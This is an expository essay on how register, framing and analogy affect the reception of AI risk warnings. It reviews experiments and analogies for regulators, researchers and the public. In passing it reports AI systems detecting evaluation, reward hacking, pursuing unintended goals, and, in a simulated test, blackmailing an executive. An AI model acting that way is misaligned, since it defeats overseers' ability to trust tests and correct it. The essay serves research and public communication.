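# Communicating AI risk to the public, policymakers and machine-learning researchers: how style affects reception

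## What register is and how reception is measured

AI risk communication means explaining the possible harms of artificial intelligence to people outside the small field that studies them. Some are proximate harms, which are close to people's present lives, such as job loss or injury to children. The most extreme is existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. Writers on the subject mostly address one of three audiences: general readers, who vote and decide what to worry about; policymakers (legislators, their staff and officials), who set rules for AI companies; and machine-learning researchers and engineers, who build the systems and will notice a sloppy claim. The same warning may reach them as an essay, a campaign leaflet, an official report or a technical paper, and people who write such warnings disagree about which style works.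 Settling that takes some care, because messages that differ in style usually differ in other ways too, and "works" can mean at least six different things.

### Register, content, frame and messenger

A register is a variety of language that suits a particular setting. In the linguistics textbook *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad analyse a register by first describing the situation, including who addresses whom, whether in speech or writing, and for what purpose. They then identify the words and structures that are common across many texts from that situation and explain what those features do there. Friends walking to a restaurant often use "I", "you" and questions because each is talking to someone who can answer. A news reporter is not addressing a particular person and has little reason to mention her own feelings, so these features are rare in news reports, though not absent.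 Registers differ in how often such features occur, so a single use of "you" does not make a news report conversational.

On this account, the language follows from the situation. Policy prose cites sources, hedges and lists options because an official may have to defend the document to somebody hostile. If a writer copies those features without knowing who will have to defend what, the result only looks like policy prose.

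Biber and Conrad reserve "style" for features that reflect the taste of an author or a period. Literary writing about AI is hard to classify under this definition. A parable is partly a matter of taste, but a writer may also choose one to hold the attention of readers who would never open a policy brief, and that is fitting language to a situation. Elevated prose is writing with a literary or solemn manner, such as parable, extended metaphor or a prophetic tone. In that sense it is a register like the others.

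Content is what a message claims, whatever the wording. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as jobs, children or extinction. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them stand out in a text, to promote a certain view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame and what to do. His best-known example is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was described as 200 people saved for certain, 72% chose it. When it was described as 400 people dead for certain, which is the same outcome, 22% did. Both versions used the same flat survey prose, so the fifty-point difference came from the frame and not the register.

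Frames for AI risk usually differ in content as well as wording. A message about lost jobs and a message about extinction make different claims, so if one does better, the reason may be the content. The term "salience" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. Entman uses it for how noticeable a piece of information is in a text. Opinion researchers use it for how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them, which is the sense that matters for AI risk.

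The messenger is the person or body that an audience takes a message to come from. Outside experiments, register usually varies with the messenger: expert panels write in policy register, and novelists mostly do not. If legislators respond better to a panel's report than to a novelist's essay, the cause may be the register, the messenger or a difference in what the two texts claim.

### One claim in four registers

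One of the main claims behind concern about existential risk is that developers cannot yet reliably check that an advanced AI system will pursue the goals they intend. The evidence for this claim is good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for policymakers, describes alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) as an open scientific problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), methods for rigorously quantifying a system's safety cannot yet give strong assurance about the most capable systems, which can now often detect that they are being tested.

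The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. While the coin stayed in place, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour, so nobody watching could have told which the agent had learned.

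A literary version of the claim might read:

> A falconer can raise a bird from the egg and fly it every evening inside a barn, where it always comes back to her glove. She still can't be certain what it will do on its first morning in an open field. The people who make the most advanced machines are walking out to that field now, and they don't yet have a sure way to know what the bird wants.

In plain prose:

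> AI companies don't yet have a reliable way to check that their most advanced systems will aim for what the companies want. A system can do well in every test and still be aiming for something else.

In policy register:

> Developers currently have no reliable way to verify that an advanced AI system will pursue the goals they intend. On present evidence, good results in tests before deployment do not show that it will.

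And in technical prose:

> Existing evaluations do not give high-confidence assurance that a frontier model in deployment pursues the objective its developers intended. Behavioural tests underdetermine the objective because models with different objectives can produce identical outputs on the test distribution, especially if they can detect evaluation.

("Frontier" models are the most capable ones, and the "test distribution" is the range of inputs that the tests cover.)

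The four versions differ in nearly every feature of their style. The first describes a person in a particular place one morning and never mentions AI by name. The plain version uses contractions and short words. The policy version qualifies its judgement with "on present evidence", so that an official can repeat it without promising too much. The technical version explains why the tests fall short, because its readers would look for the reason. Its last clause, about detecting evaluation, goes a little beyond what the other three say, which shows how hard it is to keep the content constant even when that is the aim.

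A few words determine what the claim means, so they must not change. Without "yet", it becomes a claim that the problem is insoluble, which many researchers would reject. Without "reliably", it becomes a claim that tests reveal nothing. "Goals" is the word most often dropped. A campaigner in a hurry will write that companies cannot make AI do what they tell it, but that is a point about obedience, which anyone who has seen a chatbot ignore an instruction already accepts. For machine-learning researchers, the difficulty is using the word at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that scientists still know little about what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so most alignment research studies behaviour instead. The falcon also adds the idea of a living creature with wants, which is not part of the claim.

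None of the four versions predicts a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a severe loss of control, one where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible: systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The claim about goals is relevant to the second condition. A writer who wants to argue for existential risk also has to argue for the other two, whichever register they use.

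Published examples keep fairly strictly to their registers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tells policymakers to prepare for "a risk whose likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a technical review, describes a related worry as "situationally-aware reward hacking" and "misaligned internally-represented goals". Reward hacking means scoring well by a shortcut that misses the point of the task, and a situationally aware system can use information about its own circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. Specialists understand both phrases immediately, but most other people need a paragraph of explanation for each.

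### Why outsiders find the claim hard to place

Vocabulary is only part of the problem, because the claim also assumes a picture of AI that many people do not have. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults for *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Asked what happens when somebody puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT, 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. In either picture, a person put every answer there and somebody can correct a bad one. Neither picture allows for a system with goals that its makers did not choose and cannot check.

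The public already associates AI with things that can make its risks hard to take seriously. For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots led with 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Readers who think of chatbots may wonder how AI could threaten anybody, while those who think of science fiction already know the story as entertainment. In *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021), the FrameWorks Institute, an American group that studies how to communicate about social issues, traced the public's unclear grasp of AI partly to talk of robots taking over and partly to deeper assumptions about intelligence and humanity. There is also no single misunderstanding to correct. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee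 and colleagues collected over 12,000 responses from Americans who offered metaphors for AI, and the metaphors varied widely.

Writers on AI risk call this gap inferential distance, the number of steps between what an audience already accepts and the claim being made. Someone who starts from the database picture has to accept first that developers train these systems instead of scripting them, then that training can produce goals nobody chose, and then that good test results do not rule out such goals. The sentence about checking goals makes sense only after those steps, and existential risk takes several more.

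### What counts as success

Reception is what an audience does with a message. Researchers measure it through several outcomes, and which outcome a study measures matters more than the size of the result.

| Outcome | What it means | How a researcher might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Readers can state the claim correctly | A short quiz on the text |
| Liking | Readers find the message interesting, well made or compelling | Repeated picks of the most and least compelling message from a small set, a method called MaxDiff |
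| Agreement | Readers accept the claim when asked | A scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" |
| Change of belief | Readers' views differ from those they held before | The same scale before and after reading |
| Salience | Readers rank the issue high among problems that matter to them | A question on the most important problems facing the country |
| Action | Readers do something | Signatures, calls to a legislator, a change of research topic |

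Suppose a bus driver reads the plain version above on a leaflet. She understands it and thinks it is well written. She agrees with it, but she already did, so her belief hasn't changed. Asked what worries her most, she names her rent. In polls, too, many people believe that AI could cause extinction but few treat it as a priority. The driver puts the leaflet away and calls nobody. A campaign would count her as a success if it measured agreement, but not if it measured calls. A reader might love the falconer passage but misunderstand it, and come away believing that AI systems are alive.

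The psychologist William McGuire set out a chain of this kind in 1969, which *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects* lists as presentation, attention, comprehension, yielding (coming to agree), retention and behaviour. Losses compound along the chain. If four in five of the people who reach each step after presentation complete it, about a third of those who receive the message end up acting (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). People do not always follow this order. Some sign a friend's petition first and work out what they think afterwards.

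Experiments also show that a text can change some opinions much more than others, so saying only that it "changed minds" can be misleading. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave one group of Americans excerpts from articles about catastrophic AI risk, and analysed only the 97 who passed a reading test. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed. The data were too weak to show or rule out a change in their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, a question much closer to the subject of the articles.

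### The two basic study designs

A pre/post survey puts the same questions to the same people before and after a message. In the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people rated their agreement with nine statements, including that AI can think and reason just as humans can. Each person then read one of five short definitions of AI as a way of finding patterns in data, and rated the statements again. Understanding improved, and 21% reported that their idea of AI had changed. Some of the gain may be simple recall, since one definition included the claim that AI has no consciousness and one of the statements was about consciousness. A pre/post survey on its own also cannot separate the effect of a text from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

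A randomised survey experiment assigns people by chance to different texts and compares their answers. With enough people, the groups start out similar in age, politics and even traits nobody measured, so the texts very likely caused any clear difference in the answers. The FrameWorks Institute ran three such experiments with 7,867 US adults in all. Some participants read a short message about AI and bias, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds. The researchers compared each message group with participants who answered the questions without reading anything first.

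An experiment that compares people who read a message with people who read nothing can show that the message had some effect, but the effect could come from its content, frame or register. To learn about register, researchers must give both groups the same claims in different words.

Hou and colleagues did roughly that for one feature of wording, language that describes AI in human terms, and they combined the two designs. They edited published articles into paired versions. In one, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do"; in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Chance decided who read which version, and everybody answered questions before and after. The effect of the wording is then a difference between two changes:

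effect = (after A − before A) − (after B − before B)

If agreement with a statement rose from 40 to 52 points among readers of version A and from 41 to 50 among readers of version B, the difference in wording would account for 3 points of version A's 12-point rise. The other 9 would have come from what the two versions shared, or from taking the survey twice.

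## How much wording matters when the claim stays the same

In one of the few controlled experiments on how wording affects beliefs about AI, Hou and colleagues changed how human the AI sounded in an article but kept every claim the same. This made little difference to readers' opinions, whereas explicit warnings did change some views. These results give some support to the idea that substance matters more than style, but the experiment varied only one feature of fairly ordinary prose, and the evidence on fear, jargon and long words is more mixed.

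### Human-like descriptions of AI

Anthropomorphic language attributes human abilities to something that isn't human. Writers on AI risk often use it because explaining how a system might pursue the wrong goal is awkward without words like "wants" and "tries". Critics object that such words make AI seem more capable than it is. They assume that human-sounding descriptions change how people think about a system, but hardly anyone had tested this assumption.

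Hou and colleagues took three published articles about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and three about recommendation systems, which choose what Netflix or Amazon shows a customer next. All six were explainers that didn't argue whether AI is good or bad. The researchers cut each set to a packet of seven or eight pages, then made the paired versions with two kinds of edit. One changes the verb, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. The other changes who is acting, so that people use AI to produce content instead of the AI crafting it by itself.

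The human-like version described recommendation systems as "smart engines which make predictions", and the other described them as "complex sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions". The second wording removes the human-like language and also mentions companies, but its readers did not blame companies more than readers of the first did when something went wrong.

The participants were Americans with no background in computer science, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine questions right on the reading test, which left 815 of the 900. Of these, 718 had read one of the four edited packets and the rest had read the warnings. Because the researchers dropped people after they had read the text, the remaining groups may not have been perfectly matched. The analysis excluded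 38 of the 200 who read about language models in less human terms, compared with 25 of the 200 who read the human-like version.

The surveys produced thirteen measures. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for mishaps such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. They judged whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, and whether they would want it to. Other questions covered loss of human control, how much safety testing can achieve and whether AI is good for society.

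### Reading a Bayes factor

Many experiments report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect. A small p-value counts against "no effect". A large one is hard to interpret, because it could mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. Hou and colleagues wanted to tell these apart, so they relied mainly on Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a ratio of two probabilities:

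BF₁₀ = p(data | there is an effect) / p(data | there is no effect)

A BF₁₀ of 5 means the data are five times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. Its reciprocal, BF₀₁, measures the evidence for no effect.

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads three times in four, and it lands heads five times in ten tosses. The probability of that result is 0.246 for a fair coin and 0.058 for the weighted one, so the Bayes factor is about 4.2 in favour of fair, whereas a p-value could only have failed to show that the coin was weighted. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 81% confident that the coin is fair.

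The weighted coin had a known bias, but nobody knows in advance how far a change of wording would shift opinion, so the researchers have to assign probabilities to a range of possible effects. Hou and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the answer scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. They treated a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong evidence, and between one-third and 3 as inconclusive.

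The Bayes factor depends on the width of the curve. A wider curve gives more probability to larger effects, so a result near zero becomes stronger evidence for no effect. For the question about society, among people who read about language models, BF₀₁ was 3.4 with a curve half the original width and 9.9 with a curve 1.5 times the original width. Both values favour no effect, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

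### Wording against warnings

With the two technologies combined, the evidence on twelve of the thirteen measures favoured no difference between the human-like and less human-like versions, by factors of 3.8 to 9.2. The evidence was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI will teach children as well as human teachers do.

The table shows average changes in three outcomes, in points on five-point scales. Each of the two wording columns averages the results for the language-model and recommendation packets.

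| Outcome | Human-like wording | Less human-like wording | Difference | Explicit warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.40 |
| Safety testing works | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.03 | −0.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.52 | −0.55 | +0.03 | −0.14 |

The differences between wordings are tiny. The evidence for this is weakest for language models taken alone, where only seven of the thirteen measures favoured no difference. A writer on existential risk would most like to know whether wording affects beliefs about losing control of language models, but that was one of the inconclusive results, with a Bayes factor of 1.9.

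The warnings came from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper feature about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak out, and an Anthropic report that its model Claude blackmailed an executive in a simulated test. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the shift on society and about 37 for the shift on safety testing.

In the bottom row of the table, agreement that humans may lose control fell in every group, even among people who had just read the warnings. This is probably because the two surveys used different statements. The first included the statement that AI can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept, while the second used the statement that humans may become unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell by 0.29 and 0.41 in the two groups that read neutral articles about language models, by about 0.7 among those who read about recommendation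 systems, and by only 0.14 among those who read the warnings. So the warnings probably did raise concern about control, compared with neutral reading. Hou and colleagues' result was inconclusive because they compared the group that read the warnings only with its own earlier answers.

Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading the warnings, and used a language model to count phrases that described the chatbot as human-like. Participants used more such phrases after reading. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, below their own cut-off of 3. The pictures also differed, which alone could have changed the descriptions. The finding is too weak to support the claim that alarming articles teach people to talk about AI as if it were alive.

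Substance can change people's views outside paid panels as well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. Views shifted more among people who knew less about the subject beforehand. The study had no comparison group, though, and people who choose to attend such an event may be unusually willing to be persuaded. The choice of subject also matters. In message tests with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that jobs and children were the strongest themes and existential risk was the weakest.

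### Human-like wording and trust

An earlier experiment measured a different outcome and found a similar result. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between invented products, such as two personal assistants or two systems for diagnosing illness online. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, was described in human-like terms and the other was not. Participants said which product they would trust for themselves, which would give its users better output, or both.

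People picked the product described in human-like wording 51% of the time on both questions, which is too close to an even split to suggest that the wording won their trust. The kind of product made more difference. When choosing for themselves, people leaned towards the human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. Age seemed to matter as well, but some age groups were very small (26 people were aged 61 to 65), and among so many comparisons a few will look significant by chance.

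The comments are more useful to a writer than the averages. Many participants distrusted both products and chose whichever could do less damage if it failed. A few did not realise that the plainer description was about AI. One read about an assistant "powered by automatic pattern matching" and wrote, "I'd trust it more than any AI". Another preferred a legal tool because they thought it did not use neural networks, but Inie and colleagues had only replaced the word "neural" with "weighted".

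Removing human-like vocabulary can change what people think a text is about. If a writer replaces "AI" with "automated statistical system" to avoid hype, readers may think the warning is about some other technology. Keeping the familiar word and changing the verbs around it is safer.

Trusting a shopping assistant is very different from believing in a catastrophe, and a forced choice between two products is a crude measure because people may like one product more. Still, both experiments looked for the effect that critics of anthropomorphic language expect, and neither found it overall.

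### Fearful and hopeful versions of a warning

Changing a text's emotional tone is a bigger edit than changing a few verbs. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans either to a control group or to read one of three articles about AI risk. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if somebody misused them or they escaped control. The fearful article covered only the dangers. The hopeful one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

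The fearful article raised concern the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9% of the fearful article's readers chose the highest level, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who chose the lowest level was a third of the control group's. The fearful article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two did.

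All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article. Readers found that article more credible than the fearful one, and people who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it. But people who reported more fear also supported regulation more, whichever article they had read. The fearful article may have gained support by frightening people and lost some by seeming less believable.

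The fearful and hopeful articles both made people more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. These effects were fairly small, and nobody checked whether the conversations took place.

A campaigner who wants a pause therefore has some reason to prefer the fearful version, while one who wants a regulator has no clear reason to prefer any of the three. But the hopeful article described efforts to reduce the risk and the fearful one left them out, so the two differed in content as well as tone. The study also used only one article per tone, so any other quirk of an article could have produced its result. The student tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and described the work as highly imperfect. The links between fear, credibility and support are only correlations. Someone already worried about AI may both feel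 more fear when reading about it and want more regulation.

### Jargon and needlessly long words

Research outside AI shows more clearly that wording matters, though mostly for how a text feels to read. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) gave 650 Americans three short paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. One version of each paragraph contained ten technical terms or acronyms, and the other used simpler words in their place. Half the participants could move the mouse over a difficult term to see its definition.

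Readers of the version with jargon rated its ease of reading at 4.57 out of 7, against 5.27 for the simpler version, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Offering definitions did not close the gap, perhaps partly because people had to look for them. The result is still evidence against the common assumption among technical writers that putting a definition beside a hard word solves the problem.

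The evidence that jargon changes opinions is weaker. Bullock and colleagues proposed a chain in which jargon makes reading harder, difficulty makes people resist the message, and resistance makes the technology seem riskier. They estimated the effect by multiplying the links. Removing jargon raised ease by 0.73 points, each extra point of ease went with 0.30 points less resistance, and each point of resistance went with 0.51 points more perceived risk:

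0.73 × (−0.30) × 0.51 ≈ −0.11

By this route, plain wording lowered perceived risk by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale and raised support for the technologies by 0.08. The experiment varied only the jargon and the definitions, so the later links are correlations between answers from the same people. The model also places resistance before perceived risk, although participants rated risk after each paragraph and answered the questions about resistance only at the end.

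Jargon made technology seem slightly riskier in the experiment, but it would be a mistake to add jargon to a warning about AI in the hope of worrying people more. The proposed explanation is that jargon makes readers resist the message, and readers who resist a warning could just as easily dismiss it. The experiment did not test warnings, so it is unknown whether jargon in them would raise or lower concern.

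Later work by the same team found that jargon also led lay readers to distrust the content and to conclude that they were bad at the subject and did not like it, according to Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests*. In Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, the lead researcher, Hillary Shulman, repeats that defining terms is not enough. These results fit the earlier ones, but they are not an independent replication.

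*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports a better-known set of experiments on needlessly long words. One experiment replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives in graduate-school application essays with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Seventy-one Stanford students then made admissions decisions on a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to +7 (certain acceptance). The original essays averaged 0.67, and the versions with the most replacements averaged −2.1.

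Clumsy synonyms might explain that result, so Oppenheimer also tested the reverse, replacing long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. The 85 students in the experiment rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original. In another experiment, readers rated Descartes as more intelligent when they read the simpler of two translations, whether or not they knew he was the author. A hard-to-read font also lowered ratings. But ratings rose when low printer toner made the text faint, perhaps because readers saw why it was hard to read and overcorrected.

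The first four experiments found effects in the same direction, but the statistical evidence is weak. On the usual two-sided test, their main p-values are about 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10, and significance usually requires a value below 0.05. The paper reports the first as below 0.05, which does not match the test statistic beside it. Four results in the same direction are better evidence than any one of them, but each experiment had fewer than a hundred students from a single university, and there appears to be no direct replication. There are other good reasons to avoid needless long words, chiefly that they slow people down, but this paper alone is weak evidence that they make an author look stupid.

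*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) identifies two possible drawbacks of simple writing. People may overestimate how well they understand an easy text, and they may think its author less expert. The first is a serious worry for AI risk, because someone can understand every word of a simple sentence about AI goals and still picture a chatbot disobeying an instruction.

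Specialists may also judge technical vocabulary differently. They already know the terms, and Oppenheimer suggested that a text without them might look like the work of an outsider. *Jargon in Science* reports mixed evidence. One team linked jargon to fewer citations, while David Markowitz's study of nearly 20,000 proposals to the US National Science Foundation found that proposals with fewer common words in their abstracts tended to win more money. Both findings are correlations, and describing expensive projects may just require rarer words.

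### Does substance outweigh style?

Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its language. That is a fair reading of the changes they made, but it goes too far as a general rule, partly because the comparison was so unequal. The wording conditions changed phrases within calm explainers. The warnings differed from those explainers in subject, argument, tone and the people quoted, and the researchers did not edit the warnings' language. A fair test would write one warning and one neutral text in two registers each, then compare whether content or register affected readers more.

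The experiment also removed one of the main effects of style, which is to keep people reading. Participants received $16.50 and had to pass a quiz, so they read to the end whether or not they enjoyed the prose. Outside a study, a dull article loses most of its readers in the first paragraph. Style may have its largest effect on who keeps reading, who remembers the argument a month later and who sends it to a friend, none of which the thirteen measures could detect.

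Small effects may still add up. If human-like wording moved one extra reader in a hundred from disagreeing to agreeing with a claim, that would be 100,000 people in an audience of ten million. An experiment would need roughly 40,000 readers for each version to detect that effect reliably, and Hou and colleagues had about 360. Months of exposure might enlarge the effect, or people might get used to the language and stop noticing it, and a single-session experiment can't show which would happen. Nobody knows which wording such a small difference would favour, so a writer with limited time should use it to improve the argument.

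These results also may not apply to other audiences. The AI-opinion experiments and the jargon experiment used American samples, mostly recruited online, and Hou and colleagues excluded people with a computer science background. A legislator's aide looking for a sentence to defend in committee, or an engineer looking for an error, reads for a different purpose than these participants did.

The largest gap in this evidence is on elevated prose. Hou and colleagues tried to keep both versions fluent and faithful to the original, so both still read like ordinary explainers, with no parable, sustained metaphor or prophetic voice. Changing "thinks" to "processes" in a magazine article is a much smaller step than turning a claim about AI goals into a story about a falconer, so their experiment provides very little evidence about how readers would respond to the story.

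## Choosing an analogy

The falconer story adds an argument to the claim about AI goals as well as changing its tone. It compares an AI system to a hunting bird, and a reader who accepts the comparison may assume that other facts about birds apply to AI too, such as the fact that a patient handler can usually win a bird's trust. An analogy implies an argument even if the writer hasn't worked out what it is. Readers can reject that argument, so it helps to know its weak points before using the analogy.

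### How an analogy argues

A common analogy in AI policy compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft. García Martínez used it with UK parliamentarians on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI, and summarises the argument in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*: AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors, and those sectors have to meet strict safety standards, so AI should have to meet strict standards too.

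The examples make the second premise concrete. Engineers must show that a bridge can withstand several times its maximum expected load. Drug companies must complete several phases of trials before a regulator approves a medicine, and aircraft makers need a regulator's certificate before a plane carries passengers.

A listener can reject an argument for regulating AI by analogy either because they object to the existing rules or because they doubt the similarity. A legislator who thinks drug approval is so slow that patients die waiting will not want to copy its rules for AI. An engineer may accept the rules for bridges but deny that AI is much like a bridge. Pointing out more similarities would not answer the legislator, nor would defending safety standards answer the engineer.

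"Comparable" is also too vague, because any two things are alike in some respects. The similarity has to be the reason for the treatment. A fuller version of the argument would be:

1. AI has feature F.
2. Society rightly requires T of medicines because they have F.
3. So society should require T of AI, unless some difference between them removes the reason.

For medicines, F might be that the makers cannot tell from the design alone whether a product is safe, and that a mistake could hurt many people before anyone noticed. The word "rightly" is necessary because a description of current law cannot by itself support a conclusion about what should happen. Under the "unless" clause, critics have to identify a difference that bears on the reason for requiring trials. AI is not a chemical, but that difference has nothing to do with why drug companies run trials.

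### High-risk industries

The industry analogy explains why a company might have to prove its product is safe, rather than others having to prove it is dangerous. It suits legislators, who already oversee such rules and can follow the analogy without understanding neural networks.

Medicines are a closer analogy for advanced AI than bridges are. Engineers can calculate the forces on a bridge from well-tested theory, but nobody has a comparable theory for advanced AI. With medicines, researchers sometimes know that a drug works without fully understanding why, and they rely on trials to find out what else it does. But a drug stays the same after its trial, whereas companies keep updating AI systems and customers connect them to new tools. Unlike a drug, an AI system may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

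That last difference makes the analogy less apt, but it is also a reason for more concern. A campaigner who says only "test AI like medicines" implies that adequate tests exist. Without them, requiring proof of safety before release may amount to forbidding release until researchers invent better tests. Some campaigners want that, but they should say so, because a legislator who discovers it later may feel tricked.

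Lawyers have a further objection to treating AI as a product. In *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI published by the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas notes that product-safety rules may miss risks that arise during development, as well as harms to fundamental rights that are hard to classify as injuries to consumers. If a system could escape its developer's control before it was sold, a check at the point of sale would come too late. A medicine is a better analogy than a toaster in this respect, because regulators also oversee the trials that take place before a drug is sold.

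### Nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) says that comparisons with nuclear technology are especially common in academic, policy and public discussion. The analogy conveys how much could go wrong and why one country acting alone might not be able to prevent it. It also appeals to researchers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) chooses it partly because people in the AI community already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence. The paper's other reasons are that the stakes are comparable and that nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on verifiable measures. It acknowledges that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly.

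The most familiar objection to comparing AI with nuclear technology is that AI spreads more easily. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while an AI model spreads cheaply once somebody releases its weights, the numbers that training produced. Inspectors can count warheads and guard uranium, but they can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The objection is weaker for training the most advanced models, which takes large numbers of specialised chips that a government could track.

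Another objection is political. Making Science Public (2024), a blog about the language of science, quotes a critic who argues that nuclear-style rules would protect technology companies from competition without stopping people from building powerful AI. Someone who holds this view may accept every claim about the danger of AI and still oppose such rules.

For a writer concerned about loss of control, the most important difference between a bomb and an AI system is that a bomb has no goals. People worry about who might launch it, not about whether it will pursue an aim its makers never intended. The nuclear analogy therefore works well for arms races and misuse, but it leaves out the claim that developers cannot check what an AI system is aiming for. It also brings in the vocabulary of deterrence, which assumes an adversary who can be threatened.

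*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* acknowledges that the two fields differ significantly but argues that critics overlook several functions of the comparison. Writers can keep its benefits by making a narrower comparison. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement compares only how much priority each risk deserves, so the fact that software is easier to copy than uranium doesn't count against it.

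### Evolution

The evolution analogy supports a prediction rather than a policy. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet it produced human beings, who mostly do not aim to leave copies of their genes. They want food, sex, friendship and status, which in ancestral conditions tended to lead to surviving children. Conditions have since changed, and people can now satisfy some of these wants without spreading their genes, for example by using contraception or drinking calorie-free sweetened drinks. According to the argument, training also selects for results, and it may likewise produce minds whose aims matched the desired results only under the conditions of training.

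Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a technical version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought it to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Unlike the industry and nuclear analogies, the argument explains how a process could reliably reward one thing and produce a mind that wants another.

The main technical objection to the evolution analogy is that selection and training act on different things. Selection changed genomes, which are far too small to specify what an adult brain knows and values. Each brain learned most of that during its own lifetime. Gradient training acts directly on the numbers inside a model that produce its behaviour. An algorithm repeatedly calculates how to change each number to improve the model's score, then adjusts them all slightly. The AI researcher Quintin Pope has argued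 since 2022 that training therefore resembles learning within a lifetime more than it resembles evolution. On that view, the relevant evidence is how a person's values form from experience and reward, and we can learn little about AI from the gap between what people want and what spreads their genes.

Critics add that natural selection had no foresight and that nobody was there to correct early humans' wrong motives, whereas developers can choose the training data, test the result and train again. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a goal, while a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. Jacob Cannell further objected in 2023 that humans, who number more than eight billion, have done extremely well by the standard of selection.

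Defenders of the analogy reply that access to a model's internal numbers does not give developers control over its goals. The training algorithm improves a score based on the model's behaviour, so if two goals would lead to the same behaviour throughout training, the score cannot favour either. Similarly, developers can correct only what they notice. In response to the point about the world's eight billion people, defenders note that birth rates have fallen below replacement level in more than half of countries, and that contraception has been widely available for only a few generations.

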